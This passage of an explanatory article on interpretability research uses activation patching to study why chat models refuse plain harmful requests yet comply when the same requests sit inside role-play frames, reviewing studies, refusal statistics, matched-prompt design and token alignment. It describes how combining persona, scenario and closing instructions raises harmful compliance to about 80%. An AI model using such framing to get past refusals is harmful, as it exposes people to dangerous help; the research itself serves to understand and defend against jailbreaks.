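# Activation patching between fictionally framed and plain harmful requests

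## What is compared and how activation patching works

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. But a model may refuse a harmful request sent on its own (the *plain request*) and then answer the same request, word for word, when it is placed inside a story, role or scenario (the *framed request*). Activation patching is a technique for finding where inside the model this difference arises. A researcher copies internal states from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and checks whether the response changes.

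Models can refuse far fewer harmful requests when the requests are framed as role-play. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) sent harmful requests from two public safety benchmarks, both plain and framed, to four chat models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only between 0% and 10.4% of the role-play versions, averaged over four frames. The frame may not account for the whole drop, because in three of the models the plain prompt included a one-line system message (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and the framed prompt did not. Gemma's format accepts no system message, so its comparison is cleaner, and its refusals also fell sharply. Since a model can fail to refuse without helping,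 Chowdhury and colleagues separately counted harmful compliance, meaning replies that give concrete help towards the harmful goal.

The framed prompt still contains the harmful request in full, so it is unclear why the frame changes the model's reply. Perhaps the frame keeps the model from representing the request as harmful. Or the model may still represent the harm without this affecting the reply, which is possible because models appear to represent harm and refusal separately. The two explanations predict the same replies but different internal states, so reading the replies can't show which is right.

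### From prompt to reply

Before a chat model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then updates all the vectors in a series of layers. Nearly all current chat models share this design, the transformer. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each vector.

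*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual picture of the process. Each token has a *residual stream*, a vector that runs from the bottom of the model to the top. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Later layers can use that result unless one of them cancels it.

Every layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, each of which takes information from the streams of some tokens and adds it to the stream of another. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the arithmetic of one layer in a form that, apart from a rescaling step, comes to this:

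h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. Each layer adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus all the contributions made so far. An experimenter can therefore replace the whole stream at one point or only the contribution of a single head or MLP.

A token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. If a frame opens before the request, the request's tokens can pick up information about the frame, and their vectors will differ from those in the plain prompt even though the words are identical. Text after the request cannot affect the request's own tokens. Only the last token has access to the entire prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at that position by computing a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The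 software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

In a chat model, a *chat template* surrounds the user's message with fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. Those between the end of the user's message and the beginning of the reply are the *answer-start tokens*. They are the same in the plain and the framed prompt, and the model reads them last. If the frame changes the response, some trace of that change must reach the final answer-start token before the model writes its first word. The two prompts also share the *request tokens*, which come earlier. Much of the experiment consists of comparing what happens at these two sets of tokens.

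### Copying a state from one run to another

An *activation* is any of the intermediate values just described, such as one token's residual stream after a particular layer, or the output of one attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the technique with two harmless sentence openings, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A model should continue one with "Rome" and the other with "Paris". The experiment then runs as follows:

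1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. This is the *source run*.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. This is the *destination run*. At one chosen layer and token, overwrite the model's activation with the saved activation from the corresponding place in the source run.
3. Leave the rest of the model alone, so that all later computation proceeds from the altered state.
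4. Compare the output with that of an undisturbed run on the Colosseum prompt, and see whether "Paris" has gained on "Rome".
5. Repeat with other layers, tokens or components.

If a patch moves the answer towards Paris, the copied state carried information about the landmark that later layers use. If nothing changes, either the state did not carry that information or the rest of the model compensated for the replacement.

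Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put such results on a common scale. Take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and call this difference D. The effect of the patch is then

(D patched − D destination) / (D source − D destination).

An effect of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved D all the way to its value in the source run. In an invented example, D is −4 in the destination run, +4 in the source run and +2 after the patch, so the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

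Activation patching can only trace properties that differ between the two prompts. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode the landmark and other properties, such as the sentence being in English and concerning a location. Patching from the Louvre prompt doesn't change those other properties, because both prompts share them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence to find where the model represents the language.

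The plain and framed prompts contain the same request, so its topic and wording cannot explain a difference in the response. But the frame changes the prompt's length, style and instructions, among other things. A patch that alters the response therefore locates something the frame changed but doesn't identify it. The direction of the copy determines what the patch tests. A *restoring patch* copies states from the plain run into the framed run to test whether refusal returns. A *removing patch* copies states from the framed run into the plain run to test whether refusal depended on the states it replaced.

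### How patching differs from probes, ablation and steering

Researchers can also study internal states with tools that need less computation, such as probes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on saved activations to predict a property, such as whether the request was harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that a representation may contain information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

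In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model refuses because of an underlying concept of toxicity or because of a surface cue, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both might be easy to read off the same activations, but only an intervention such as patching can show which one the refusal depends on.

*Ablation* is a blunter intervention than patching. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks which of the model's abilities are impaired. This removes everything the component was contributing, so if a chat model stops refusing, it may have lost something specific to refusal or its ability to understand the sentence. Ablation also tends to push a model further than patching does into states that it never reaches in normal use. A patch inserts a state that the same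 model produced from a real prompt, although that state may still be unusual in combination with the activations around it.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, changing the state from h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often the mean activation over prompts that produce one behaviour minus the mean over prompts that produce another. Every prompt receives the same addition, whereas patching inserts the state from one particular source prompt and has no strength to tune. Steering therefore shows that adding v can change behaviour, while patching tests whether the state the model computed for the plain request would change its response to the framed one. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once and may work through pathways largely unrelated to the natural mechanism. A similar objection applies to patching the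 whole residual stream, since this replaces everything the stream holds at that position.

### The refusal direction

Much of the recent work on refusal builds on the steering experiments in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one mean from the other to get a *refusal direction* in the space of activations. When they added this direction, models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased it, refusal of harmful requests largely disappeared, which shows that the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it. *There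 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the claim that there is only one such direction. It compares 11 categories of refusal and reports a geometrically distinct direction for each, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities or unclear instructions. Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The refusal direction is still useful for measuring whether a patch has moved a model towards refusing, but these findings are a reason not to treat it as the whole mechanism.

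### From drug trials to refusals

Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin for the headaches, which also affects their health. Part of the drug's total effect therefore runs through the aspirin, which statisticians call a *mediator*. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers began altering the activations of neural networks in 2017 and 2018, and the approach spread more widely after Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020.

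In that study, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", the model GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. The researchers then kept the nurse sentence but set one component to the value it takes in the "man" sentence. The resulting change in the ratio is the component's *indirect effect*, and the procedure is essentially activation patching under another name. It has a large advantage over a drug trial because a model can process the same sentence with and without the intervention, while a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

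Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a larger version of GPT-2 on prompts such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and then restored single states from a run without noise. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLPs rather than attention.

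Results like this make patching attractive because they identify a layer, a token and a type of component. But this result depended on the method. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one subject for another instead of adding noise, the clear peak in the middle layers mostly disappeared. The peak with noise was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into abnormal states, and they recommend using pairs of real prompts.

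*Refusal mechanisms*, a write-up of early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, applied the paired design to refusal. The prompts all ask how to make some object, which is dangerous in 16 cases and harmless in the other 16. The experimenters copied states from the dangerous runs into the harmless ones. Copying the residual stream at a single template token just after the request, in the early-to-middle layers, was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. The refusal still mentioned pie, so the copied state seems to have carried something closer to "this is harmful" than to the identity of the dangerous object. Copying only six attention heads at that token had a weaker effect. The model gave a nervous-sounding offer to help with the pie, and it refused outright only when the experimenters doubled the heads' contribution. They also concluded that the model has other routes to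 refusal that do not need these heads.

That experiment used one model, 32 prompts and one sentence pattern, and only the object changed between paired prompts. A fictional frame keeps the request the same but changes the text around it, which makes plain and framed prompts harder to match.

All of these experiments require reading a model's internal states and overwriting them during a computation. A commercial service that returns only text allows neither. The published studies of refusal therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Chowdhury and colleagues ran all their tests on local copies of such models. A company could run these experiments on its own closed models, but outsiders cannot check whether the findings carry over to closed models.

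## Writing matched pairs of plain and framed requests

A patch traces only what differs between the two prompts, so any accidental difference could also explain the result. Besides the fiction, a frame usually adds length, moves the request further from the start of the prompt, sets a tone, gives the model a job and calls for a particular kind of answer. More careful patching cannot show which of these a restoring patch has undone, so the experimenter has to write prompts that vary these differences separately.

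Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ narrowly for exploration, since a small difference makes it easier to tell what each component tracks. They recommend a wide range of prompts for confirming a finding. For fictional frames, this means starting with prompts that differ in one part of one frame, and then testing whether the result holds for other frames and requests.

### Four prompts for each request

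*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) treats a prompt as the product of two factors, the goal of the request and its framing, and assumes for simplicity that nothing else matters. Varying the two factors separately gives four prompts:

| | Plain | Framed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | the harmful request on its own | the same request inside the frame |
| **Benign** | the benign counterpart on its own | the counterpart inside the same frame |

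The benign counterpart is a harmless request with the same topic, grammar and output format as the harmful one. Each comparison between cells answers a different question:

- Harmful plain against harmful framed gives the whole effect of the frame on a harmful request. The restoring and removing patches run between these two prompts.
- Benign plain against benign framed gives the effect of the frame when there is no harm to refuse.
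- Harmful plain against benign plain shows how the model distinguishes harm from harmlessness without a frame.
- Harmful framed against benign framed shows how much of that distinction is left inside the frame.

To find the part of the frame's effect that is specific to harmful requests, subtract one change from the other:

(harmful framed − harmful plain) − (benign framed − benign plain)

Here each term is a rate, such as the percentage of requests refused. The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues contains all four rates for AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. When requests were framed as historical case studies, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 13.3%, while its refusals of benign counterparts fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. The result is −74.6 − (−1.1), or −73.5 percentage points, so nearly all of the drop was specific to harmful requests. Gemma's refusals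 of harmful requests fell by 40.0 points, from 52.7% to 12.7%, but its refusals of benign counterparts also fell by 17.3 points, from 18.1% to 0.8%. In Gemma, the frame seems to have suppressed refusal in general, including mistaken refusals.

Even a large difference of this kind doesn't show that the fiction is responsible. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar four-cell test, which crossed harmful or safe example texts with a neutral instruction or an instruction to imitate them. With harmful texts about sports, the instruction to imitate raised the rate of misaligned answers from 1.6% to 53.9%, while with safe texts the rate stayed at zero. The paper notes that ordinary instruction-following predicts exactly this pattern. The same objection applies to frames. If a frame ends by demanding a full answer, the demand can only change the reply to a request that the model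 would otherwise refuse. The model answers benign requests anyway, so their refusal rate hardly changes, and subtracting that change leaves the demand's effect counted as part of the frame's effect on how the model handles harm.

The same experiment also shows how easily accidental differences arise. Its safe texts were about 17 or 18 words long and its harmful ones 33 or 34, so the texts differed in length as well as content, and the researchers needed a further test to remove the length difference.

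Large datasets with these four cells already exist. WildJailbreak, described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains harmful and benign requests in both direct and disguised versions, including 82,728 disguised harmful ones and 78,706 disguised benign ones. But it was built for safety training, and its disguised requests convey the harmful goal in a more convoluted way. This is a serious drawback for patching, because if the request itself has been reworded, a changed response could come from the new wording rather than from the surrounding text.

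### A fifth prompt without the fiction

A fifth prompt tests whether any long passage before a harmful request would weaken refusal. It places the request after a non-fictional preamble of the same length as the frame, such as a factual paragraph on a harmless subject. If the model still refuses after the preamble but complies inside the frame, length and position do not explain the difference. If it complies in both cases, the fiction may be irrelevant.

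If the frame also has closing instructions, a stricter version keeps them and replaces only the role and scenario with neutral text. This addresses the objection about instruction-following, because both prompts contain the same instructions to answer.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) separates length from content in a related way. It scatters the pieces of a harmful objective through background text and varies only the length of that text (0, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens), while the objective and the final question stay fixed.

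A preamble can change how often models refuse even if it contains no fiction. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), placing a harmless question and answer before a small request made all nine models less likely to comply with the request. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested prefixes in which the user claims a legal role, which raised refusal in small models. The exact wording also mattered in at least some models. On 200 requests from the category that models refused most, a paraphrase of the lawyer prefix with the same length and style barely changed Llama's refusals (11 against 12) but raised Apertus's from 34 to 57.

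A single non-fictional preamble is too few, because one that increases refusal would make the fictional frame look more potent than it is, and one that lowers refusal would hide a real effect. Several preambles with different wordings, none containing a claim of authority, would show roughly how much refusal varies for reasons unrelated to fiction.

### The role-play study

The most detailed published use of matched plain and framed requests is the study by Chowdhury and colleagues. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both public benchmarks. They wrote a benign counterpart for each request by hand and inserted both versions at the same place in each of four frames.

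The frames present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack that tests an organisation's defences) or a historical case study. All four give the model a professional role and read more like work assignments than short stories, so results from them may not carry over to frames that ask for a scene or a dialogue.

Averaging over the four frames also hides considerable variation. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5 refused none of the harmful requests inside the academic frame and 17.3% inside the historical one. Qwen3 refused none in any frame. An experiment with only one frame could therefore find that framing eliminates refusal or only reduces it, depending on the frame.

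### Splitting a frame into parts

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into three segments to find out which part matters. The *persona* comes before the request and gives the model an identity and an assignment. The *scenario* surrounds the request and makes it part of the invented situation. The *closing instructions* follow the request and set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

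Each segment can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the prompt, from the plain request to the complete frame. The researchers kept the request and the wording and order of the remaining segments fixed. They ran all eight versions on 257 AdvBench pairs and 200 HarmBench pairs. The averages for harmful requests over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 were:

| Segments around the request | Refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
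|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 13.9 |
| Persona | 73.3 | 17.7 |
| Scenario | 64.0 | 19.3 |
| Closing instructions | 64.6 | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6 | 50.5 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3 | 50.9 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7 | 65.8 |
| All three | 4.4 | 80.2 |

Adding the scenario to a plain request raised harmful compliance by only 5.4 points, but adding the same scenario to a prompt that already had the closing instructions raised it by 39.4 points. Each segment had only a small effect on its own. If these separate effects added up, the complete frame would produce harmful compliance of about 35%, but the actual figure was 80.2%.

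The scenario's effect is easier to study by patching between the request with closing instructions and the same request with both closing instructions and the scenario. These prompts differ only in the scenario, yet the model behaves very differently on them. Someone who compared the plain request with the scenario-only version would find little change in behaviour to trace, and might conclude that scenarios are unimportant.

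The table also gives a reason to count refusal and harmful compliance separately. Refusal was almost the same for persona plus scenario (23.6%) as for scenario plus closing instructions (23.7%), but harmful compliance differed by 15.3 points.

A language model labelled the responses and marked 9,302 of 58,496 labels as uncertain in the full set, which includes Qwen3. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how the results would change if every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the least favourable way. Across all four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, or by 9.9 points in the worst case. The claim that the two segments reinforce each other is less secure. Without the persona, the scenario's effect was 35.0 points larger when the closing instructions were present than when they were absent, but the worst-case range for this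 difference runs from −10.2 to +64.4. With the persona, the estimated difference is −9.2 points. The extreme values would require a very particular pattern of labelling errors, but the finding that the scenario matters alongside closing instructions is clearly better supported than the claim of reinforcement.

The segments also combine several features. The scenario segment includes quotation marks around the request, so adding the scenario also turns the request into quoted text. The closing instructions of the red-team frame contain simulation language, so removing the persona and scenario doesn't remove all the role-play. Removing a segment also shortens the prompt, so the eight versions differ in length. None of them replaces the missing segment with neutral text, which the stricter fifth prompt would do.

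### Which requests to keep

Chowdhury and colleagues kept only the requests that a model refused when plain, because a frame can't remove a refusal that didn't occur. For each model, benchmark and frame, they divided these requests into two groups. In the *reversed* group, the frame removes the refusal. In the *retained* group, the model still refuses inside the frame.

The retained group is useful because its prompts contain the same frame. An internal change that appears in both groups may be caused by the frame and be unrelated to the loss of refusal. A change that appears mainly in the reversed group is a better candidate for explaining that loss.

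The trouble is that effective frames leave hardly anyone in the retained group for the comparison. Llama refused 457 of the 520 plain AdvBench requests, and these divided as follows:

| Frame | Reversed | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Academic threat analysis | 453 | 4 |
| Military intelligence | 452 | 5 |
| Red-team exercise | 417 | 40 |
| Historical case study | 393 | 64 |

An average over four requests is unreliable because one odd request can shift it substantially. The comparison is impossible for Qwen3 because all 512 eligible AdvBench requests ended up in the reversed group under every frame. To check their internal comparison of the two groups, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated it with a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 retained requests. A weaker frame is therefore more useful for this comparison than one that nearly always works.

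Even with 64 requests, the groups differ in more than whether the model refuses the framed request. Nobody assigned requests to them at random, and the requests that a model still refuses inside a frame may be the most blatant ones. The reversed group also includes every reply that isn't a refusal, even empty and irrelevant ones.

Selecting requests on an observed refusal can also create a spurious effect. Suppose a model samples its words partly at random and refuses a certain request half the time. If an experimenter keeps the request after seeing one refusal and reruns it inside a frame that has no effect, the refusal will still disappear half the time. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this by always picking the highest-scoring token, so that the same prompt gives the same reply. Another option is to run every prompt several times, select on the refusal rate, and measure the baseline on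 fresh runs. *Door-in-the-Face* used ten runs of each item in each condition. Neither method helps when a request is so borderline that any extra text would change the outcome, but the neutral preamble would expose such cases.

Eligibility also depends on how the experimenter detects refusal. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the original groups are based on a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. By that measure, Gemma refused only 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests. In the separate runs for the eight-version study, where a language model judged the replies to 257 AdvBench requests, the figure was 98.8%. The requests and runs were not identical, but the wide gap suggests that the phrase search missed many of Gemma's refusals and so excluded eligible requests. The Gemma calculation in the four-cell example above is therefore rather uncertain.

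### Faults in the published pairs

The most obvious fault in the role-play study is that, for Llama and both Qwen models, only the plain prompts had a system message. The eight-version study used the same system-message policy throughout, and refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, so the missing message can't explain most of the drop. The role-play study's main internal measurements still come from the original, mismatched prompts, although Gemma, which had no system message in either condition, showed the same internal pattern.

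Some of the counterparts are also flawed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that one AdvBench counterpart was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the results of their later interventions by at most 0.81 points. They also excluded five pairs from the Qwen3 data because the harmful and benign texts were identical. Nobody independently validated the remaining counterparts.

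The benign framed cell seems to have a more serious problem. On 258 benign counterparts in the red-team frame without its persona, the judge labelled only 14.3% of Llama's replies useful. It labelled 57.4% disrupted (repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant) and 31.4% harmful compliance, even though the requests were meant to be harmless. With the closing instructions alone, 65.1% of replies were useful and 8.1% disrupted, but the judge still labelled 39.5% harmful.

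Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell whether the model had drifted into harmful material, the model had written ambiguous defensive content, or the judge had mislabeled its replies. If a security-themed frame leads the model to produce harmful content from a harmless request, the frame contributes some of the harm, and the benign framed cell no longer represents harmlessness. If the judge was wrong, the harmful compliance figures for harmful requests are also in doubt. Either way, the cell has too few useful replies to show that a patch preserves normal helpfulness.

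*Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of overtly alarming language that real attackers seldom use and that seems designed to set off safety mechanisms. Removing the harmful goal from one of these prompts normally removes the alarming words too, so even a well-made counterpart usually differs from it in vocabulary as well as harm. A component that responds only to certain words would then look like a detector of harmful intent. One remedy is to add harmless requests that keep the alarming words.

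### Hand-written, slot-swapped and model-generated counterparts

Writing hundreds of counterparts by hand is slow, and the faults above show that it doesn't guarantee quality. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used a more mechanical method in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They had a language model, Kimi-K3, turn each AdvBench request into a template with slots for the action and its object, then fill the slots with a harmless action and object from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For example, a request for a tutorial on something harmful becomes a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

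A program then rejected pairs with leftover placeholders, remnants of the harmful phrase, or large differences in length. Kimi-K3 checked the rest. Of the 500 pairs, 377 remained.

Itai and colleagues compared slot-swapped pairs with the usual alternative, in which the harmful and harmless prompts come from separate datasets and share no templates. They computed a steering direction from 64 pairs of each kind. The direction from slot-swapped pairs consistently had a larger effect on whether Qwen3-4B declined to answer, which is consistent with the unmatched prompts having mixed differences of style and format into the other direction. However, the test questions were also slot-swapped pairs, which may have favoured the direction computed from similar pairs.

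Slot-swapping controls grammar very well but does not control the topic. Meal planning differs from a crime in almost every respect, not just in harmfulness. Hand-written counterparts of the kind Chowdhury and colleagues wanted keep the topic the same but control the wording less tightly. For research on refusal, leaving the topic uncontrolled is probably the greater risk, because a model could easily represent "this is about weapons" without representing "this is a request for harm".

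A third method is to have a model write counterparts that keep as much of the original topic and wording as possible. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of four prompts built this way: a request that a model should decline because its subject doesn't exist, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable counterpart to each. Each counterpart had to keep the opening and key terms of the original, and at least half of the distinct words across the two prompts had to appear in both.

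Fixed rules cut the 600 initial pairs to 475, and a model's quality ratings cut them to 384. Automatic checks on the twins left 269 complete sets. Son and colleagues then required all six of their models to decline both problem requests and answer both twins, which left 213 sets. People reviewed 75 of these, and their verdicts agreed well with the model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). All four prompts in a set used the same formatting and the same system prompt, if any, which avoids the mismatch in the role-play study.

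The last filter keeps only the sets on which every model behaved as intended, so it selects clear-cut cases. Son and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous and borderline requests may be underrepresented. These may be the requests that a frame influences most.

Automatic checking is also weaker when the same model wrote the pairs. Itai and colleagues note that Kimi-K3's biases could enter during writing or checking, and that fixed rules only partly correct for them. *Membrane* (2026) ran the same risk by using a single model to write benign counterparts for HarmBench, which has none, and to act as attacker and judge in the experiments. However, it added human validation of the pairs.

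Human review of a sample, as in *Membrane* and the work of Son and colleagues, would take little effort to add to any of these methods. It should cover both prompts and replies, in their plain and framed versions. Both slot-swapped and model-generated pairs passed their checks without a frame. Llama's poor replies to benign requests in the red-team frame suggest that a benign counterpart can work when plain but fail once the frame is added.

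## Aligning tokens when the two prompts differ in length

A patch copies a state from one position in the source run to the corresponding position in the destination run. When two prompts differ only in a single name, the corresponding positions are obvious. But a framed request may be many times longer than the plain one, and then "the same position" has no obvious meaning. The experimenter must choose which positions to pair, and the choice affects what the patch tests.

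In an invented example, a plain request is 15 tokens long and its framed version is 120. The framed version has a persona and scenario at tokens 1 to 70, the request at tokens 71 to 85, and closing instructions at tokens 86 to 120. These numbers count only the user's message. Both prompts then end with the same answer-start tokens, of which Llama has four.

Counting tokens from the start doesn't align the two prompts, because the fifth token of the plain prompt is part of the harmful request, while the fifth token of the framed prompt is part of the persona. Counting from the end doesn't work either, because the request's last token is at the end of the plain message but 35 tokens before the end of the framed one.

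Some patching software applies a default alignment rule without warning. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score replies during the training of chat models. Its patching code cuts the source run to the length of the destination run if the source is longer, then copies states from the first token onwards. This is correct for Nadaf's purpose of comparing two replies to the same prompt, because the two texts begin identically.

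With the example prompts, the same code would write the plain request's states over the beginning of the persona and leave the request at tokens 71 to 85 unchanged. In the other direction, it would write persona states over the plain request and the answer-start tokens. Neither mistake would cause an error message, but the second might make the model produce nonsense, which a crude measure could count as a loss of refusal.

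### Matching the tokens that both prompts share

The simplest solution is to patch only the answer-start tokens, pairing them in order across the two prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced states in Llama this way when they tested the parts of their frames.

Patching only the final token's state tests whether the frame's influence has reached the end of the prompt by a given layer, but it can't show which earlier tokens that influence came from. At the very top of the model, the patch is uninformative because it just reproduces the source run's prediction for the first word. Lower down, it can miss part of the effect because the remaining layers can still get information about the frame from the other tokens.

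The request tokens are the other candidates for alignment. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, matched tokens by content in a similar situation, where adding a prefix of length m meant that token i of the original prompt corresponded to token i + m of the prefixed one. In the example m is 70, so framed tokens 71 to 85 correspond to plain tokens 1 to 15. A restoring patch writes the 15 plain states into the framed run and leaves the other 105 tokens of the message unchanged. A removing patch uses the same pairs but copies states from the framed run into the plain run. The frame's own tokens have no counterpart in the plain run.

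Patching the request's states from the plain prompt into the framed one tests whether the frame changed them in a way that matters. If refusal doesn't return, the frame may have left those states essentially intact, or information from the altered states may already have passed to later tokens. Information from the request reaches the closing instructions and answer-start tokens layer by layer, so a patch at layer 20 can't undo what reached them at layer 10.

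Chen's results show how much the choice of tokens can matter. The prefix was a short series of trained vectors rather than readable text, and it pushed three models into wrong answers on logic problems. Chen copied states from the run without the prefix into the run with it, and measured how much of the shift in the answer's score this removed (1 means all of it). At the latest layer tested below the top, the results were:

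| Model | All prompt tokens | Last token only | Logic problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Patching only the logic problem had no effect in any of the models, and patching only the last token had a sizeable effect in just one. Patching all prompt tokens had the largest effect, but that patch also covered the instructions and the answer cue, so we can't tell from it which tokens were responsible. Trained vectors may act differently from a fictional frame, but the table is a good reason to patch the request tokens and the answer-start tokens both separately and together.

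A frame that consists only of closing instructions can also be used to test the request matching. It comes after the request and can't affect the request's states, so patching the request tokens should do nothing, apart from tiny rounding differences. If patching does have an effect, the matching is probably off by a token, or the prompts differ before the request, for example because only one has a system message, as in the role-play study's original Llama and Qwen prompts.

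### Averages and labelled spans

When two stretches of text play the same role but differ in length, the experimenter can average the states over each stretch and compare the averages. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for the request tokens and the answer-start tokens, averaging first over the tokens and then over the requests. The method would still work if rewording made the framed request 17 tokens long instead of 15.

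However, an average is not the state of any real token. Writing it into all 15 request tokens would erase the differences between the words. For one of their interventions, Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added a multiple of the difference between two averages to each answer-start token:

v = μ(without the segment) − μ(with the segment)

Here each μ is the average answer-start state over a set of harmful requests, either with or without one segment of the frame. This method preserves the differences between neighbouring tokens. But it is steering rather than patching, and it can't show which token within the stretch matters.

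Another option is to average the effects of patching instead of the states, so that every patch uses a state from an actual run. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters in words, patches one token at a time, calculates how much of the correct behaviour each patch restores, and then averages the results over templates and token lengths.

To pool effects across many prompts, the experimenter needs to know which tokens play the same role. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use a *schema*, which divides every prompt in a dataset into labelled spans. In a sentence about how long a war lasted, "war" might carry the label "subject". In another sentence, the two words "Black Plague" would carry the same label. Every token belongs to exactly one span. The method calculates a score for each token separately,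 adds up the scores within each span, and averages over the N prompts:

score of a span = (1/N) × Σ over prompts of (Σ over tokens in the span of the token's score)

(Haklay and colleagues score connections between components rather than tokens, but they pool the scores in the same way.)

A schema makes it possible to pool results but doesn't determine which state to copy. The plain request has no persona, so it can't supply a source state for the persona span. Schemas are more useful for comparing framed prompts, for example when the same frame surrounds requests of 12, 15 and 20 tokens. Prompts that share a schema must have the same spans in the same order, so a frame that gives its rules before the request can't share a schema with one that gives them afterwards.

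Adding up scores across positions creates two further problems. Haklay and colleagues measured both in GPT-2 small by ranking the connections between its components. First, positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel out. With cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections differed from a ranking without it, whereas changing only the data sample altered 3.9%. Second, sums favour connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one position. This changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for a change of sample.

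Haklay and colleagues use these figures to argue against adding up scores over the whole prompt. Adding up scores within a long span can cause the same problem. If each of the 70 tokens before the request had a score of 0.01, their total of 0.7 would exceed a single answer-start token's score of 0.5. It therefore makes sense to report the largest score in each span as well as the sum.

The labels themselves can be too coarse. In one task, GPT-2 had to complete a year later than the starting year in the sentence. A language model that wrote a schema from the text alone put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When it also received information about which tokens most affected GPT-2's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. An experimenter who wrote the frames knows where the persona and scenario begin and end, but those divisions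 may not match the ones that affect the model's output, since a single phrase could account for most of the persona's effect.

### Stretching the shorter prompt

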